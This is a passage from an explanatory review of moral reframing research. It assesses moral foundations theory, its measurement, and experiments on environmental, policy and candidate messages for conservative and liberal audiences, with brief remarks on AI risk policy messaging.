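# Moral reframing and AI risk messages for conservative and progressive audiences

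## Moral foundations, framing and how persuasion is measured

Moral reframing is a political persuasion technique in which a speaker argues for the same position using the audience's moral values instead of the speaker's own. American social psychologists developed it mainly on environmental issues. Researchers have since tested it on military spending, immigration, presidential candidates and, more recently, the risks of advanced AI. Most of the evidence comes from the United States, where the two audiences are conservatives and liberals (or progressives).

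In *The moral roots of environmental attitudes*, Feinberg and Willer (2013) gave two groups of readers different arguments for protecting the environment, and gave a third group a history of neckties for comparison. The first group read that humans are harming and destroying nature, and that the reader ought to care for it and protect it. The pictures beside the text showed a forest reduced to stumps, a barren coral reef and land cracked by drought. The second group read that the environment has become polluted and contaminated, and that people need to clean and purify it. Their pictures showed a cloud of pollution over a city, a person drinking dirty water and a forest covered in garbage.

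A message's frame is the reason it gives for caring about an issue. Two environmental texts can reach the same conclusion, one by appealing to harm and the other by appealing to purity. Environmental campaigners usually talk about harm, and psychologists have reported that purity matters more to conservatives than to liberals, so the purity text is a moral reframing for a conservative audience. Unlike compromise, reframing does not require the speaker to give up part of what they are asking for.

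### Moral foundations theory

The claim about purity comes from moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues first developed to describe differences between cultures. *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Different Sets of Moral Foundations* (Graham, Haidt and Nosek, 2009) applied it to American politics. Graham, Haidt and Nosek distinguished five kinds of moral concern: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity (also called purity). They called care and fairness individualizing foundations because these protect individuals, and called the other three binding foundations because they hold groups together.

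Haidt arrived at the list by looking for virtues that appear in many cultures and for which evolutionary theorists had already published a plausible origin. Loyalty, for example, fits accounts of how humans formed coalitions, and sanctity fits accounts of disgust and the avoidance of contamination. According to the theory, everyone is born with a first draft of all five foundations, which upbringing and culture then revise. Its political hypothesis is that liberals build their morality mainly on care and fairness, whereas conservatives draw on all five about equally.

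Researchers usually measure moral foundations with Graham, Haidt and Nosek's *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* (2008), which has 30 scored items, six per foundation. In half of them, respondents rate how relevant something is to judging right and wrong, such as whether someone suffered emotionally or did something disgusting. In the other half, they agree or disagree with statements, such as that chastity is an important and valuable virtue. Each answer is scored from 0 to 5, so foundation scores range from 0 to 30. The average politically moderate American scores 20.2 on care, 20.5 on fairness, 16.0 on loyalty, 16.5 on authority and 12.6 on purity. Generally, liberals score a bit higher than moderates on care and fairness and much lower on the other three, while conservatives show the opposite pattern.

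In the first study by Graham and colleagues, 1,613 visitors to a research website rated an early set of relevance items. With age, gender, income and education held constant, a shift of one standard deviation along the political scale was associated with an average shift of about a quarter of a standard deviation in a foundation score. Respondents across the spectrum agreed that care and fairness are very relevant, and the researchers called the differences "neither binary nor absolute". In a later study, they asked people how much money they would want for acts such as kicking a dog in the head or renouncing their citizenship. Conservatives wanted much more than liberals to violate loyalty, authority or purity. With religious attendance and demographics held constant, they also wanted slightly more than liberals to violate care or fairness, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

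### The argument for reframing

The case for moral reframing, which Feinberg and Willer largely set out in 2013, runs as follows:

1. The two camps weigh the moral foundations differently.
2. Moral convictions, and the emotions that go with them, shape political attitudes.
3. Advocates argue from the foundations of their own camp. On the environment that means harm.
4. The other camp therefore meets few arguments that touch what it weighs most, and is less inclined to see the issue as a moral one.
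5. An argument for the same position that draws on the other camp's foundations matches that camp's convictions.
6. A matched argument persuades. The audience comes to hold the issue as a matter of right and wrong (a change that psychologists call moralization) and moves toward the position.

Step 3 also has decent support on issues other than the environment. In their review *Moral reframing*, Feinberg and Willer (2019) describe an experiment in which they offered a cash prize for persuading political opponents. Fewer than 10% of participants on either side wrote an argument based on the other side's values. The problems are mostly in the first and last steps of the chain.

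### Do the camps really differ?

Some doubts about step 1 concern the questionnaire's precision. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently a set of items measures the same thing, should be around 0.7 or higher for most purposes. In the early studies by Graham and colleagues it was 0.39 for the authority items in one set and 0.24 for the loyalty items in another. Wormley, Scott and colleagues (2023) found in *Measuring Morality*, using data on 464,229 people, that the five-foundation model fits much better once the statistics allow for the two kinds of item, so a score partly reflects the type of question. Random noise of this sort is more likely to hide a difference between the camps than to create one.

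The more serious worry is that the questionnaire may not measure the same thing in different groups. Comparing average scores makes sense only if a liberal and a conservative with equal concern for purity would, on average, give the same answers, a condition statisticians call scalar invariance. If churchgoers took "standards of purity and decency" to be about sex and secular respondents took it to be about hygiene, their averages could differ even if both groups cared equally about purity. The lecture notes *Operationalising Moral Foundations Theory* report that attempts to establish scalar invariance for the original questionnaire have mostly failed. A companion lecture, *The Argument and Some Objections*, concludes that step 1 of the case for reframing is therefore not yet justified, though this does not show that it is false.

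That complaint probably goes a little too far. The failures came from comparisons between countries, between Black and White Americans, and between religious and non-religious people. None directly compared American liberals with American conservatives. In a representative sample of 2,282 Swedish adults, the questionnaire met the standard for most of the group comparisons that researchers ran, including left against right. The religious comparison is still a concern, because it involved the purity items and American conservatives are on average more religious than liberals.

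A 2023 revision of the questionnaire fixes part of this. It splits fairness into equality (equal treatment) and proportionality (reward according to contribution), and it has scalar invariance for every foundation except purity. PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures* (2024) reports that, on the new version, conservatives score higher on loyalty, authority, purity and proportionality, and liberals on care and equality. The basic pattern therefore holds with a better questionnaire, though it is least certain for purity, the foundation used in Feinberg and Willer's environmental text. The split also means that fairness as a whole is no longer a liberal foundation, so a frame about people getting what they have earned ought to suit conservatives.

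Blumenau and Lauderdale, in *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Very Similar Sets of Foundations When Comparing Moral Violations*, object to asking about abstract principles at all. They showed 2,375 Americans pairs of concrete wrongs, such as a man who lies about how many days he has taken off work and a man who punishes his dog by leaving it out in the rain, and asked which was worse. Across 74 wrongs, their estimated severity ratings for left and right correlated at 0.91, where 1 would be perfect agreement. When another American sample compared the questionnaire's abstract statements in the same way, the correlation was 0.37. It is hard to say which figure matters for persuasion, because a campaign text full of words like "patriotism" resembles the questionnaire, while a photograph of someone drinking dirty water is closer to the concrete cases.

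The scores also depend on which group people have in mind. In *The Effect of Ideological Identification on the Endorsement of Moral Values Depends on the Target Group*, some participants answered a version of the questionnaire that named a group in every item, so that "justice" became justice for liberals, for conservatives or for the middle class. The link between ideology and moral values changed with the group named. Some of the apparent difference in values may therefore reflect loyalty to different groups.

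Kivikangas, Fernández-Castilla and colleagues, in *Moral foundations and political orientation*, pooled 89 samples from research that had used the questionnaire. They found support for some basic differences between liberals and conservatives. But according to The Psychologist's summary of their conclusions, the differences are less clear-cut than earlier work had suggested and carry over less well between countries and political cultures. Step 1 looks true on average, but it is a poor guide to what any particular conservative cares about.

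### Why should a match persuade?

If the questionnaire results are right, conservatives weigh all five foundations about equally. A purity argument should then match their convictions no better than a harm argument does, which would undermine steps 5 and 6. *The Argument and Some Objections* also makes this point, and later studies strengthen it by finding that care was the top value for most conservatives and most progressives.

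One possible reply is that the purity argument is new to conservatives, whereas they have heard the harm argument for decades and have made up their minds about it. If so, the purity argument's unfamiliarity would matter more than the moral foundation it appeals to, and its advantage would fade as campaigners adopted it.

In their review, Feinberg and Willer favor as the main explanation that people find it hard to dismiss an argument that appeals to their own convictions. They also describe two other explanations. A matched message may be easier to take in, or it may lead readers to think that the speaker belongs to their own side. Wolsko and colleagues provide some evidence for the second, having found that morally reframed environmental appeals persuaded conservatives largely because they took the values to be coming from a conservative source. If that is the whole explanation, an advocate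 whom the audience already knows to be a liberal would gain little from reframing.

The review also lists reasons why a reframed message might fail: its link to the foundation is too weak, its case is not compelling, or other arguments overwhelm it. These reasons are sensible, but they make the theory hard to refute, because a defender can blame any null result on how the message was written. Researchers can address this by checking beforehand that readers recognize the intended frame.

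### How a survey experiment yields an effect

Nearly all the tests are survey experiments. Researchers randomly assign respondents to read different messages, or none, and compare their answers. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything except what they read, so the difference between their answers estimates the message's effect. Respondents usually answer within minutes of reading, and the effect measured then may not last.

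If 47% of a control group support a law and 52% of those who read the message do, the effect is 5 percentage points. When people answer on a scale, researchers divide the difference between the two groups' averages by the standard deviation, which measures how widely answers spread around their average. A difference of 0.3 on a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.5 is an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. The two units can be roughly converted because, on a yes-or-no question where opinion splits near the middle, one standard deviation is about 50 percentage points. An effect of 0.1 standard deviations is then about 5 points.

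Without a control group, a study that compares a purity text with a harm text can find a difference in how conservatives respond but can't show how it arose. The purity text may have persuaded them, or the harm text may have backfired, moving them away from the position compared with people who read neither. Feinberg and Willer count only a handful of reframing studies with a control condition.

### What 1,000 respondents can show

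A survey experiment with 1,000 people, half conservative and half liberal, has four cells of 250 if half of each group reads the message.

The effect among conservatives is the difference between two averages, each from 250 people. Its standard error is √(1/250 + 1/250), or 0.089 standard deviations. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that, or about ±0.18 standard deviations, which is about 9 percentage points on an evenly split question. A 5-point effect would be well within that margin, too small to distinguish reliably from zero.

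It is harder to show that a frame works only on conservatives, because the effect on conservatives must be larger than the effect on liberals, and that comparison involves all four averages. The standard error rises to √(4/250), or 0.126, and the margin of error to about 0.25 standard deviations, or 12 points.

Suppose the message moves conservatives by 0.20 and liberals by 0.05, and only the conservative effect is larger than its margin of error. The difference between the two effects is 0.15, with a margin of error of 0.25, so the data are compatible with a frame that works much better on conservatives and also with one that works slightly better on liberals. Small studies are therefore weak evidence that a frame works on only one camp, even when the effect in that camp is statistically significant.

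Studies this small also exaggerate differences between camps. In this design, a difference has to reach about 0.25 to be significant. If the true difference is 0.1, any significant estimate in the right direction will be at least two and a half times the true size, and journals tend to publish significant estimates. To lower the threshold to 0.1, the researchers would need about 1,540 people per cell, or over 6,000 in all.

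Feinberg and Willer's experiment with the harm and purity texts had 308 participants across three conditions. An even split into liberals and conservatives would leave about 50 people per cell, and a margin of error of roughly 0.55 standard deviations for the difference between the two groups' framing effects. Their analysis used the full seven-point ideology scale, which keeps more information than a two-way split but can't make up for such a small sample.

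Flexibility in the analysis makes matters worse. If a team runs ten independent comparisons and no true effect exists in any of them, the chance that at least one comes out significant at the 5% level is about 40%. Preregistration largely removes this flexibility by having researchers file their hypotheses and analysis plan before they see the data.

### What AI risk messages ask for

A message about AI risk also has a frame and a request. Most requests are for one of four things: rules that would make developers test their systems for dangerous abilities before release, legal liability for the harm those systems cause, a pause in building more powerful systems, or international agreements that would bind rival countries to the same limits. Many of these requests are motivated by existential risk from AI, the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control.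 The request can change how well a frame fits. An appeal to patriotism fits testing rules meant to keep dangerous tools from foreign enemies much better than it fits a treaty that has to include those enemies.

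## The first experiments, on the environment

Feinberg and Willer tested the harm and purity texts in the last of their paper's five studies. They first looked for evidence that liberals see the environment as a moral issue more than conservatives do, and that environmental campaigners talk mostly about harm. Reframing would have little to fix if campaigners already used every kind of moral argument, or if conservatives already saw the issue as a moral one.

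### Who moralizes the environment?

Feinberg and Willer recruited 187 people through Craigslist pages in 15 American cities and had them read about an ordinary day in a man's life. In one version the man recycled his plastic water bottle after lunch, in another he threw it in the garbage, and the third didn't mention the bottle. Participants then rated how moral he was on a scale from 1 to 6. Liberals rated him 4.54 if he recycled, 4.31 if the bottle wasn't mentioned and 3.59 if he threw it away, so throwing the bottle away lowered his rating more than recycling raised it. Conservatives' ratings did not differ significantly between the versions.

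Feinberg and Willer's findings about conservatives mostly describe moderates. Participants placed themselves on a scale from 1 (extremely liberal) to 7 (extremely conservative), and their average was 2.93. Feinberg and Willer ran a regression on everyone's answers and reported its predictions for people one standard deviation (1.31 points) above and below that average. Their "conservative" is therefore at 4.24, just to the right of the scale's midpoint, and their "liberal" is at 1.62, close to the extreme. Their other samples lean left by a similar amount.

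In the next study, 476 undergraduates rated how important it is to behave in an environmentally friendly way and explained their answer in two or three sentences. Coders who did not know the hypotheses scored how much each explanation relied on ideas of right and wrong. More liberal students gave more moral reasons, but the correlation was only 0.14, so ideology accounted for about 2% of the variation in those scores. The correlation between liberalism and environmental attitudes was 0.28, and moral reasons statistically explained part of it.

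This is weak evidence that seeing the environment as a moral issue makes people care about it. The students gave their rating first and justified it afterwards, and someone who has just said the environment isn't very important is unlikely to explain why in terms of right and wrong.

### What campaigners talk about

To find out which moral foundations campaigners use, Feinberg and Willer collected 51 persuasive environmental videos from YouTube, all professionally made, no longer than two minutes and with at least 10,000 views. They also collected 232 opinion pieces that the New York Times, the Wall Street Journal and USA Today printed between January 2009 and March 2011. Coders rated how much each item drew on each foundation, from 0 (not at all) to 6 (extremely).

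| Foundation | Videos | Opinion pieces |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Care (harm) | 3.66 | 2.47 |
| Fairness | 2.43 | 2.14 |
| Loyalty | 2.69 | 1.44 |
| Authority | 2.23 | 1.83 |
| Purity | 2.21 | 1.24 |

Harm was the most common argument in both sets, by a wide margin in the videos and a narrow one in the opinion pieces. The opinion pieces are a slightly odd sample because they include both writers who were skeptical about environmental problems and writers who wanted action. Even so, someone following the debate in those years would have met the harm argument far more often than the purity argument.

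### The harm, purity and necktie texts

Feinberg and Willer then ran the experiment, again recruiting through Craigslist. They modeled both environmental texts on newspaper opinion pieces and ended each with things people can do to help. The purity text included lines such as "pollution in our environment inevitably contaminates us and our bodies". The third group read about neckties.

Afterwards, participants reported how strongly they felt disgust and four other emotions. They then answered three sets of questions about their general attitudes (for instance, whether it is important to protect the environment), their support for environmental legislation, and their belief in global warming.

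The table below gives the differences among conservatives, in points on the answer scale. The last column is the second minus the first.

| Outcome (conservatives) | Purity text vs. harm text | Purity text vs. neckties | Harm text vs. neckties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General attitudes | +0.60 | +0.39 | −0.21 |
| Support for legislation | +0.56 | +0.29 | −0.27 |
| Belief in global warming | +0.64 | +0.42 | −0.22 |

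The purity text did better than both the harm text and the necktie text on all three outcomes. But its advantage over the necktie text on legislation, probably the outcome campaigners care about most, fell just short of significance (p = .07).

The last column shows why the neckties were worth including. Conservatives who read the harm text scored slightly lower on every outcome than those who read about neckties. Feinberg and Willer count this as no effect, which is reasonable for such small differences. Still, the differences make up between a third and a half of the purity text's advantage over the harm text.

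Liberals' general attitudes did not differ significantly between the three texts. Among people who read the purity text, the gap between liberals and conservatives was no longer significant for general attitudes or support for legislation. The gap in belief in global warming shrank but remained.

The sample was small and contained few conservatives. Its average ideology score was 3.06, with a standard deviation of 1.32. If the scores were roughly bell-shaped, only about 40 of the 308 participants would have placed themselves at 5 or higher, or around 14 for each text. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how committed conservatives respond.

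The two texts also differed in more than their moral foundation. The purity text and its pictures were largely about pollution reaching people, while the harm pictures showed damage to nature. A reader who worries more about their own health than about nature might well prefer the purity text without caring about purity.

### Recycling

Agreeing with a questionnaire item takes little effort, so it would help to know whether reframing changes what people do. Kidwell, Farmer and Hardesty (2013), in *Getting Liberals and Conservatives to Go Green*, tested this with recycling appeals. They based one set on the individualizing foundations, which they expected to suit liberals, and another on the binding foundations, which they expected to suit conservatives.

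In one study, the researchers measured stated intentions to recycle. In another, a longitudinal field study, they followed people's actual recycling over time. They report that appeals worked when they matched the audience's moral foundations, and a press release, *Learning to recycle* (2013), quotes their conclusion that such appeals "can influence both sustainable intentions and behavior".

The field study is some of the best evidence in this early work because it tracked behavior over time, but it has limits as a guide to politics. The New Republic's *This Is How to Convince Conservatives to Recycle* describes the subjects as college students. Recycling is also a household habit that a conservative can take up without supporting any law, so it is easier to ask for than a carbon tax.

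If each appeal works best on the camp it was written for, a campaign that sent everyone the binding appeal would get less recycling from liberals than one that sent them the individualizing appeal. The result implies a missed gain among liberals, not a backfire, which a comparison of matched with mismatched appeals can't detect.

### Patriotism

In an early experiment described in Feinberg and Willer's review, Feygina, Jost and Goldsmith (2010) told participants that protecting the environment was consistent with the "American way of life" and so a patriotic duty. This led people high in system justification, a tendency to defend the existing social order that goes along with conservatism, to report stronger intentions to protect the environment. It also made them more likely to sign an environmental petition.

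In *Red, white, and blue enough to be green*, Christopher Wolsko, Hector Ariceaga and Jesse Seiden (2016) extended the idea with an appeal that combined three binding themes: respect for authority, the purity of nature and love of country. According to Pacific Standard's *How to Appeal to a Conservative’s Inner Conservationist*, they found that conservatives' views "shifted substantially in the pro-environmental direction" after the appeal. They were more cautious about generalizing, writing that such appeals "may have consistent positive effects" on a range of attitudes and behaviors.

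The appeal combined the three themes, so the result can't show which of them produced the effect. A campaigner who used only the patriotic theme would be guessing that it was the one that worked.

The main finding also covers only conservatives, so it is not evidence of a gain or a loss among liberals. Wolsko doesn't seem to have regarded the binding appeal as a message for everyone. In a 2016 university press release, *Framing discourse around conservative values shifts climate change attitudes*, he called for research on more neutral messages that would appeal to both liberals and conservatives.

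### Does it matter who is speaking?

Conservative readers in Wolsko's study guessed that the message came from their own side, but the researchers measured that guess without controlling it. Hurst and Stern (2020) made the source part of the experiment.

The researchers deliberately chose a difficult topic. In a pilot study, they asked students whether they agreed with five statements about the environment, and the least supported was that the United States should transition away from fossil fuels. They then recruited 924 self-described liberals and conservatives for two surveys through Prolific, an online survey platform. The first survey included both groups and the second only conservatives. Participants read one of two messages in favor of the transition. The researchers attributed the message to a liberal, neutral or conservative nonprofit.

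Ohio State University's *How to talk about the environment with people of either political leaning* (2020) quotes parts of both messages. The conservative message praised freedom and innovation, promised to "cut ties with terrorist nations" and described patriotic American companies creating thousands of jobs in renewable energy. The liberal message accused corporations of unfairly exploiting the environment for profit while everyone else suffers the consequences, and promised safer jobs with fair wages. Both covered pollution, the economy, jobs and worker safety.

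In one of the surveys, 49% of conservatives who read the conservative message from a conservative nonprofit said they were now more likely to support the transition, compared with 29% of conservatives who read the liberal message from a liberal nonprofit. This 20-point gap can't be attributed to the frame, because the two groups differed in both the message and its source.

Accounts of the study differ on how effective the frame was by itself. Caldwell (2020), in *How communication about environmental issues can bridge the political divide*, writes that the conservative frame was more effective with conservatives, "especially" when it came from a conservative source. Ohio State University reports that it worked only with a conservative source. Hurst told Caldwell that "the moral frame alone wasn't effective" and that the combination of frame and source was key. On that reading, the source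 mattered a great deal, even though participants knew only which side's causes the unnamed nonprofits supported.

This fits poorly with the 2013 experiment, in which an opinion piece from no particular source persuaded conservatives. The difference may come from the topics. It is easy to agree that protecting the environment is important, whereas Hurst and Stern chose the transition from fossil fuels because it was unpopular. The 2013 result may also be partly due to chance, since it is based on so few conservatives. Chen (2026), who set out to retest Hurst and Stern's findings, notes that a later replication found no effect of moral reframing on environmental intentions.

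Hurst and Stern's main outcome is also weaker than it sounds. They asked people whether they were more likely to support the transition than before reading, and people are not very good at judging how much a message has changed their minds. A conservative who likes seeing a conservative group make a patriotic argument might say "more likely" to signal approval. The study also had no group that read nothing, so it is unclear whether the conservative message persuaded people or the liberal message put them off. Conservatives could easily have taken offense at the passage about corporations.

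Liberals mostly responded the same way whichever message they read. The conservative message did not alienate them, even when it came from a conservative group. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to use such a message in public, where both camps will see it. But the test was fairly easy, since most liberals already agreed with the conclusion. Caldwell cites a Pew Research Center survey from January 2020 in which 85% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans said that protecting the environment should be a top priority for the president and Congress.

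### Why did the messages work?

Conservatives care about harm too, so it is still unclear why a purity text would persuade them more than a harm text. Purity texts might fit their values better, lead them to think that other conservatives agree, or contain arguments they have not heard before.

Feinberg and Willer's evidence for a better fit comes from how much disgust readers reported. Conservatives reported much more disgust after the purity text than after the harm text, by 1.61 points, while liberals reported about the same after both. In Feinberg and Willer's statistical analysis, disgust explained part of the purity text's effect on conservatives. They concluded that the text had led conservatives to see the environment in moral terms.

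That conclusion goes beyond the data. Garbage and dirty water disgust people who have no moral opinion about them, and the experiment did not directly measure whether participants saw the environment as a moral issue. In addition, the researchers randomized which text people read but not how disgusted they felt, so people already inclined to agree may have reported more disgust. Kidwell and colleagues' evidence has the same weakness. They found that matched appeals worked on conservatives because conservatives considered them clearer and easier to relate to, but readers who agree with a message are also likely to call it clear.

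*Green and Good?* (2024) tested fit more directly, in a preregistered experiment that measured the moral foundations of 715 American adults and used climate messages in five moral frames. Messages that matched a person's own foundations did not increase support for climate policy and were not rated as more effective, but mismatched messages were rated as less effective. This fits the necktie comparison, where part of the purity text's advantage came from the harm text doing badly. Avoiding arguments that put an audience off may matter more than finding ones that appeal to it, although a message's rated effectiveness is only a rough guide to whether it changes minds.

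The second explanation, that the message signals agreement from one's own side, has the best experimental support, because Hurst and Stern randomized the source. But a signal can't fully explain the results, because a conservative label should then have been enough whatever the message was, and Hurst describes the combination of label and frame as the key. Readers may not have believed, though, that a conservative nonprofit would write an attack on corporate greed. Huang, Yang and Chu (2022), in *Framing Climate Change Impacts as Moral Violations*, point out that few studies of moral frames have looked at whether readers find the message credible.

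There is also some evidence that reframing can work when readers know the speaker is an opponent. Feinberg and Willer's review cites an experiment in which conservatives became more supportive of a Democratic candidate who appealed to patriotism and tradition.

The idea that conservatives respond to a fresh argument is the hardest to test with these experiments, because the content analysis is as consistent with it as with the idea that the argument fits their values better. Purity was the rarest foundation in both the videos and the opinion pieces, so the purity text was probably new to most readers as well as conservative in its appeal. Liberals' lack of movement is not evidence against the idea, because they had less room to move. Kidwell and colleagues' finding about clarity counts against it a little, because unfamiliar arguments are usually harder to follow.

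To test whether the purity argument works on conservatives because it is new to them or because it fits their moral values, researchers could compare it with a harm argument that conservatives are equally unlikely to have heard. If the harm argument did just as well, advocates could set moral foundations aside and look for arguments that their audience has not already rejected.

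## Experiments on other political issues and on candidates

The environmental experiments mostly tested whether moral reframing could move conservatives toward a position that liberals already held. If the technique is general, it should also move liberals toward conservative positions and work on issues where people hold firmer opinions than they do about recycling.

Day, Fiske, Downing and Trail (2014) tested moral frames on both liberals and conservatives in *Shifting Liberal and Conservative Attitudes Using Moral Foundations Theory*. They took liberal and conservative positions on a range of issues and wrote one-sentence versions that invoked each of the five moral foundations. They distinguished entrenching, which strengthens a view the reader already holds, from persuading, which moves the reader toward the other side's position. For example, a moral case for free markets might entrench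 a conservative's views, while a moral case for regulating business might change them. Moral reframing is meant to persuade, so a study that averages the two effects can appear to succeed when it has only strengthened views that readers already held.

Jansson and Strimling (2025) reported in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives* that the sentences moved both liberals and conservatives toward the liberal positions but moved only conservatives toward the conservative ones. Liberals moved toward the liberal positions after binding as well as individualizing sentences, which fits poorly with the idea that an argument has to match the reader's values. Feinberg and Willer suspected that single sentences were too short to have a consistent effect, and their next studies used texts of roughly 260 to 350 words.

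### What people write when they want to persuade

Feinberg and Willer published six studies in 2015. In the first two, fewer than 10% of participants wrote arguments based on the other side's values. In one, 93 liberals who supported same-sex marriage wrote four or five sentences to convince conservatives who opposed it. In the other, 84 conservatives tried to convince liberals that English should be the official language of the United States.

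Most participants (74% of the liberals and 70% of the conservatives) argued from their own side's moral foundations. About a third of the liberals and 14% of the conservatives also attacked the values of the people they were trying to persuade. Some liberals, for instance, told religious opponents that their faith should play no part in the country's laws. The liberals were nearly four times as likely to contradict conservative values as to appeal to them.

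Participants may not have tried very hard, since the only reward for a persuasive argument was entry in a $50 draw. But the results are consistent with the earlier content analysis of environmental videos and opinion pieces, whose creators presumably put effort into persuading people.

### Four issues

In the other four studies, Feinberg and Willer tested reframed texts on two liberal positions and two conservative ones. For the liberal positions, a purity text on health care argued that leaving people uninsured leads to more unclean, infected and diseased Americans, and a loyalty text on same-sex marriage described same-sex couples as proud and patriotic Americans. For the conservative positions, a fairness text on military spending presented the military as a way for disadvantaged people to overcome poverty and inequality, and a fairness text on official English argued that the policy would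 help immigrants avoid discrimination and find better jobs.

The table shows how much more the target camp supported each position after reading the reframed text than after reading the comparison text, on a five-point scale.

| Position (participants) | Target camp | Reframed text vs. comparison | Difference | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Obama's health care law (258) | Conservatives | Purity vs. fairness | +0.38 | 0.03 to 0.72 |
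| High military spending (306) | Liberals | Fairness vs. loyalty and authority | +0.52 | 0.18 to 0.86 |
| Same-sex marriage (261) | Conservatives | Loyalty vs. fairness | +0.58 | 0.18 to 0.98 |
| Same-sex marriage (same study) | Conservatives | Loyalty vs. a history of skiing | +0.52 | 0.02 to 1.02 |
| Official English (278) | Liberals | Fairness vs. a history of neckties | +0.42 | 0.07 to 0.77 |

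Half a point is an eighth of the scale, a large effect for one short article. But the intervals are wide, and three of them barely exclude zero. Even if every true effect were as large as its estimate, four studies like these would all reach significance only about a quarter of the time, so the true effects are probably smaller than the estimates in the table.

As in the 2013 experiment, the differences are predictions for someone one standard deviation from the sample's average ideology. For conservatives, that meant a score just below 5 on a seven-point scale where 4 is moderate, which is a little further right than in 2013 but still only mildly conservative. The health care text's advantage on a second outcome, support for universal health care in general, fell just short of statistical significance.

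The same-sex marriage study is the most informative because it included the usual fairness argument, a reframed loyalty argument and a neutral text about skiing. Conservatives who read the fairness text supported same-sex marriage about as much as those who read the neutral text, so the loyalty text did better because it persuaded them, not because the fairness text backfired. The official English study had a neutral text but no loyalty text, so it shows that a fairness argument can persuade liberals on this issue, but not that it works better than the argument conservatives normally make.

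In most of these studies, people who already supported the position responded about the same to every text. The exception was same-sex marriage, where liberals who read the loyalty text scored 0.44 lower than those who read the fairness text (p = .049) and 0.21 lower than those who read about skiing, though the second difference was not significant. Feinberg and Willer attribute the general lack of change among supporters to a ceiling effect, since liberals' support for same-sex marriage averaged 4.54 out of 5. That can explain why the fairness text didn't raise liberals' support, but not why the loyalty text would lower it. A result so close to the significance threshold could easily be chance, but it's the first hint in this research that a reframed message might reduce support among people who already agree.

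The military spending study also provides evidence on whether reframed arguments work because they are new to the audience. Feinberg and Willer asked participants how original the article was and whether the military helps to reduce inequality. Each answer statistically explained part of the fairness text's effect on liberals when analyzed separately. When the researchers analyzed both together, only the belief about inequality still mattered. This is evidence against novelty as the main explanation, but it has the same weakness as the earlier evidence on disgust, and agreeing that the military reduces inequality is close to agreeing with the article itself.

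### Do conservatives need a different argument?

Feinberg and Willer responded to the objection that conservatives weigh all five foundations about equally. They said the questionnaire wasn't designed to compare one person's scores across foundations. They also argued that if conservatives did care equally about all five, any moral argument should have persuaded them, but the fairness text on same-sex marriage didn't.

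Jansson and Strimling tested this with nine issues instead of one. American participants rated their agreement with nine positions on a scale from −100 to 100, then rated the same positions again about a week later. Just before the second rating, one group read a short binding argument for each position, another read a short individualizing argument, and a control group read no arguments. The researchers analyzed responses from 375 people who completed both surveys and passed the attention checks. The table shows the average change in agreement.

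| | No argument | Binding arguments | Individualizing arguments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conservatives | −3.5 | +4.5 | +5.7 |
| Liberals | −3.3 | −5.5 | +5.6 |

Compared with the control group, conservatives moved 8 points after binding arguments and 9 points after individualizing ones, a difference that was far from statistically significant. Liberals moved about 9 points after individualizing arguments. After binding arguments, they were slightly below the control group, but that difference could be noise.

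Based on these numbers, switching from care and fairness to loyalty and purity makes an argument no more persuasive to conservatives and less persuasive to liberals. The experiment is fairly small, with around 50 people per cell, but averaging over nine issues makes each person's score much less noisy than an answer about one issue.

The average, however, mixes the two effects that Day and colleagues separated. The nine positions included high military spending and a ban on pornography as well as universal health care and same-sex marriage. A conservative whose agreement rose could have become more convinced of a conservative position or been persuaded of a liberal one. Jansson and Strimling warn that their data are too noisy to analyze issue by issue. So individualizing arguments may mostly strengthen conservatives' existing views, and changing those views may take binding arguments, as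 the same-sex marriage result suggests. But I put more weight on nine issues than on one, and the simplest reading is that liberals and conservatives differ less in which arguments move them than the case for reframing assumes.

### Attacks on Trump and Clinton

Moral reframing can also work against a candidate. *Morally Reframed Arguments Can Affect Support for Political Candidates* (Voelkel and Feinberg, 2018) tested attack messages about ten weeks before the 2016 presidential election. In the first experiment, 397 Americans read an attack on Donald Trump. The loyalty version said that he had dodged the draft during the Vietnam War and encouraged Russian agents to spy on the United States. The fairness version said that he discriminated against Muslims.

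The loyalty attack reduced conservatives' support for Trump more than the fairness attack did. Conservatives who read the loyalty attack rated their likelihood of voting for him at 56 out of 100 on average, compared with 75 for those who read the fairness attack. They also felt colder toward him and were less willing to accept him as president.

The second experiment, with 392 people, did the same with Hillary Clinton. The fairness version criticized her for taking millions of dollars from Wall Street banks for speeches, and the loyalty version said she had failed the American ambassador and soldiers in Benghazi. Among liberals, her base, the average likelihood of voting for her was 63 after the fairness attack and 76 after the loyalty attack. Their warmth toward her was also lower after the fairness attack, by a similar amount, but they were equally willing to accept her as president after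 either message. The researchers couldn't show that the choice of attack mattered more to liberals than to moderates or conservatives, because that comparison wasn't statistically significant on any outcome.

Each candidate's opponents had little support to lose, but the attack that worked better on the candidate's base did slightly worse among these opponents. Conservatives were more willing to accept Clinton as president after the fairness attack (26 out of 100) than after the loyalty attack (10). Liberals put their chance of voting for Trump at 8 after the loyalty attack and 2 after the fairness attack. The gap among liberals wasn't significant in the published analysis, but Völkel and Feinberg (2016) note in the paper's preprint that it becomes significant under a test that allows the spread of answers to differ between groups.

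These results are weaker evidence for reframing than they look, partly because neither experiment had a control group. The fairness attack on Trump cited his suggestion to temporarily ban Muslims from certain countries from entering the United States, a proposal some conservatives liked. The message may have raised their support for him, in which case part of the 19-point gap came from that increase rather than from the loyalty attack lowering support. Voelkel and Feinberg acknowledge the problem and point to earlier studies that did have control groups, but those studies were about different issues.

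Second, the attacks made different accusations, such as dodging the draft and discriminating against Muslims, so the experiments can't separate the effect of the moral foundation from the effect of the accusation. This might not matter to a campaign manager, since the practical advice is to pick accusations that the other side cares about.

### A progressive who talks about family and country

Candidates can also use the other side's values to promote themselves. *Moral reframing increases support for economically progressive candidates* (2023), by Voelkel and others, tested this in two experiments on 4,138 people in total. One was preregistered and used a nationally representative probability sample, a much better design than that of most earlier work. The overall sample is also about ten times as large as in either of the 2016 experiments, so the margin of error for a frame's effect is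 about a third as large.

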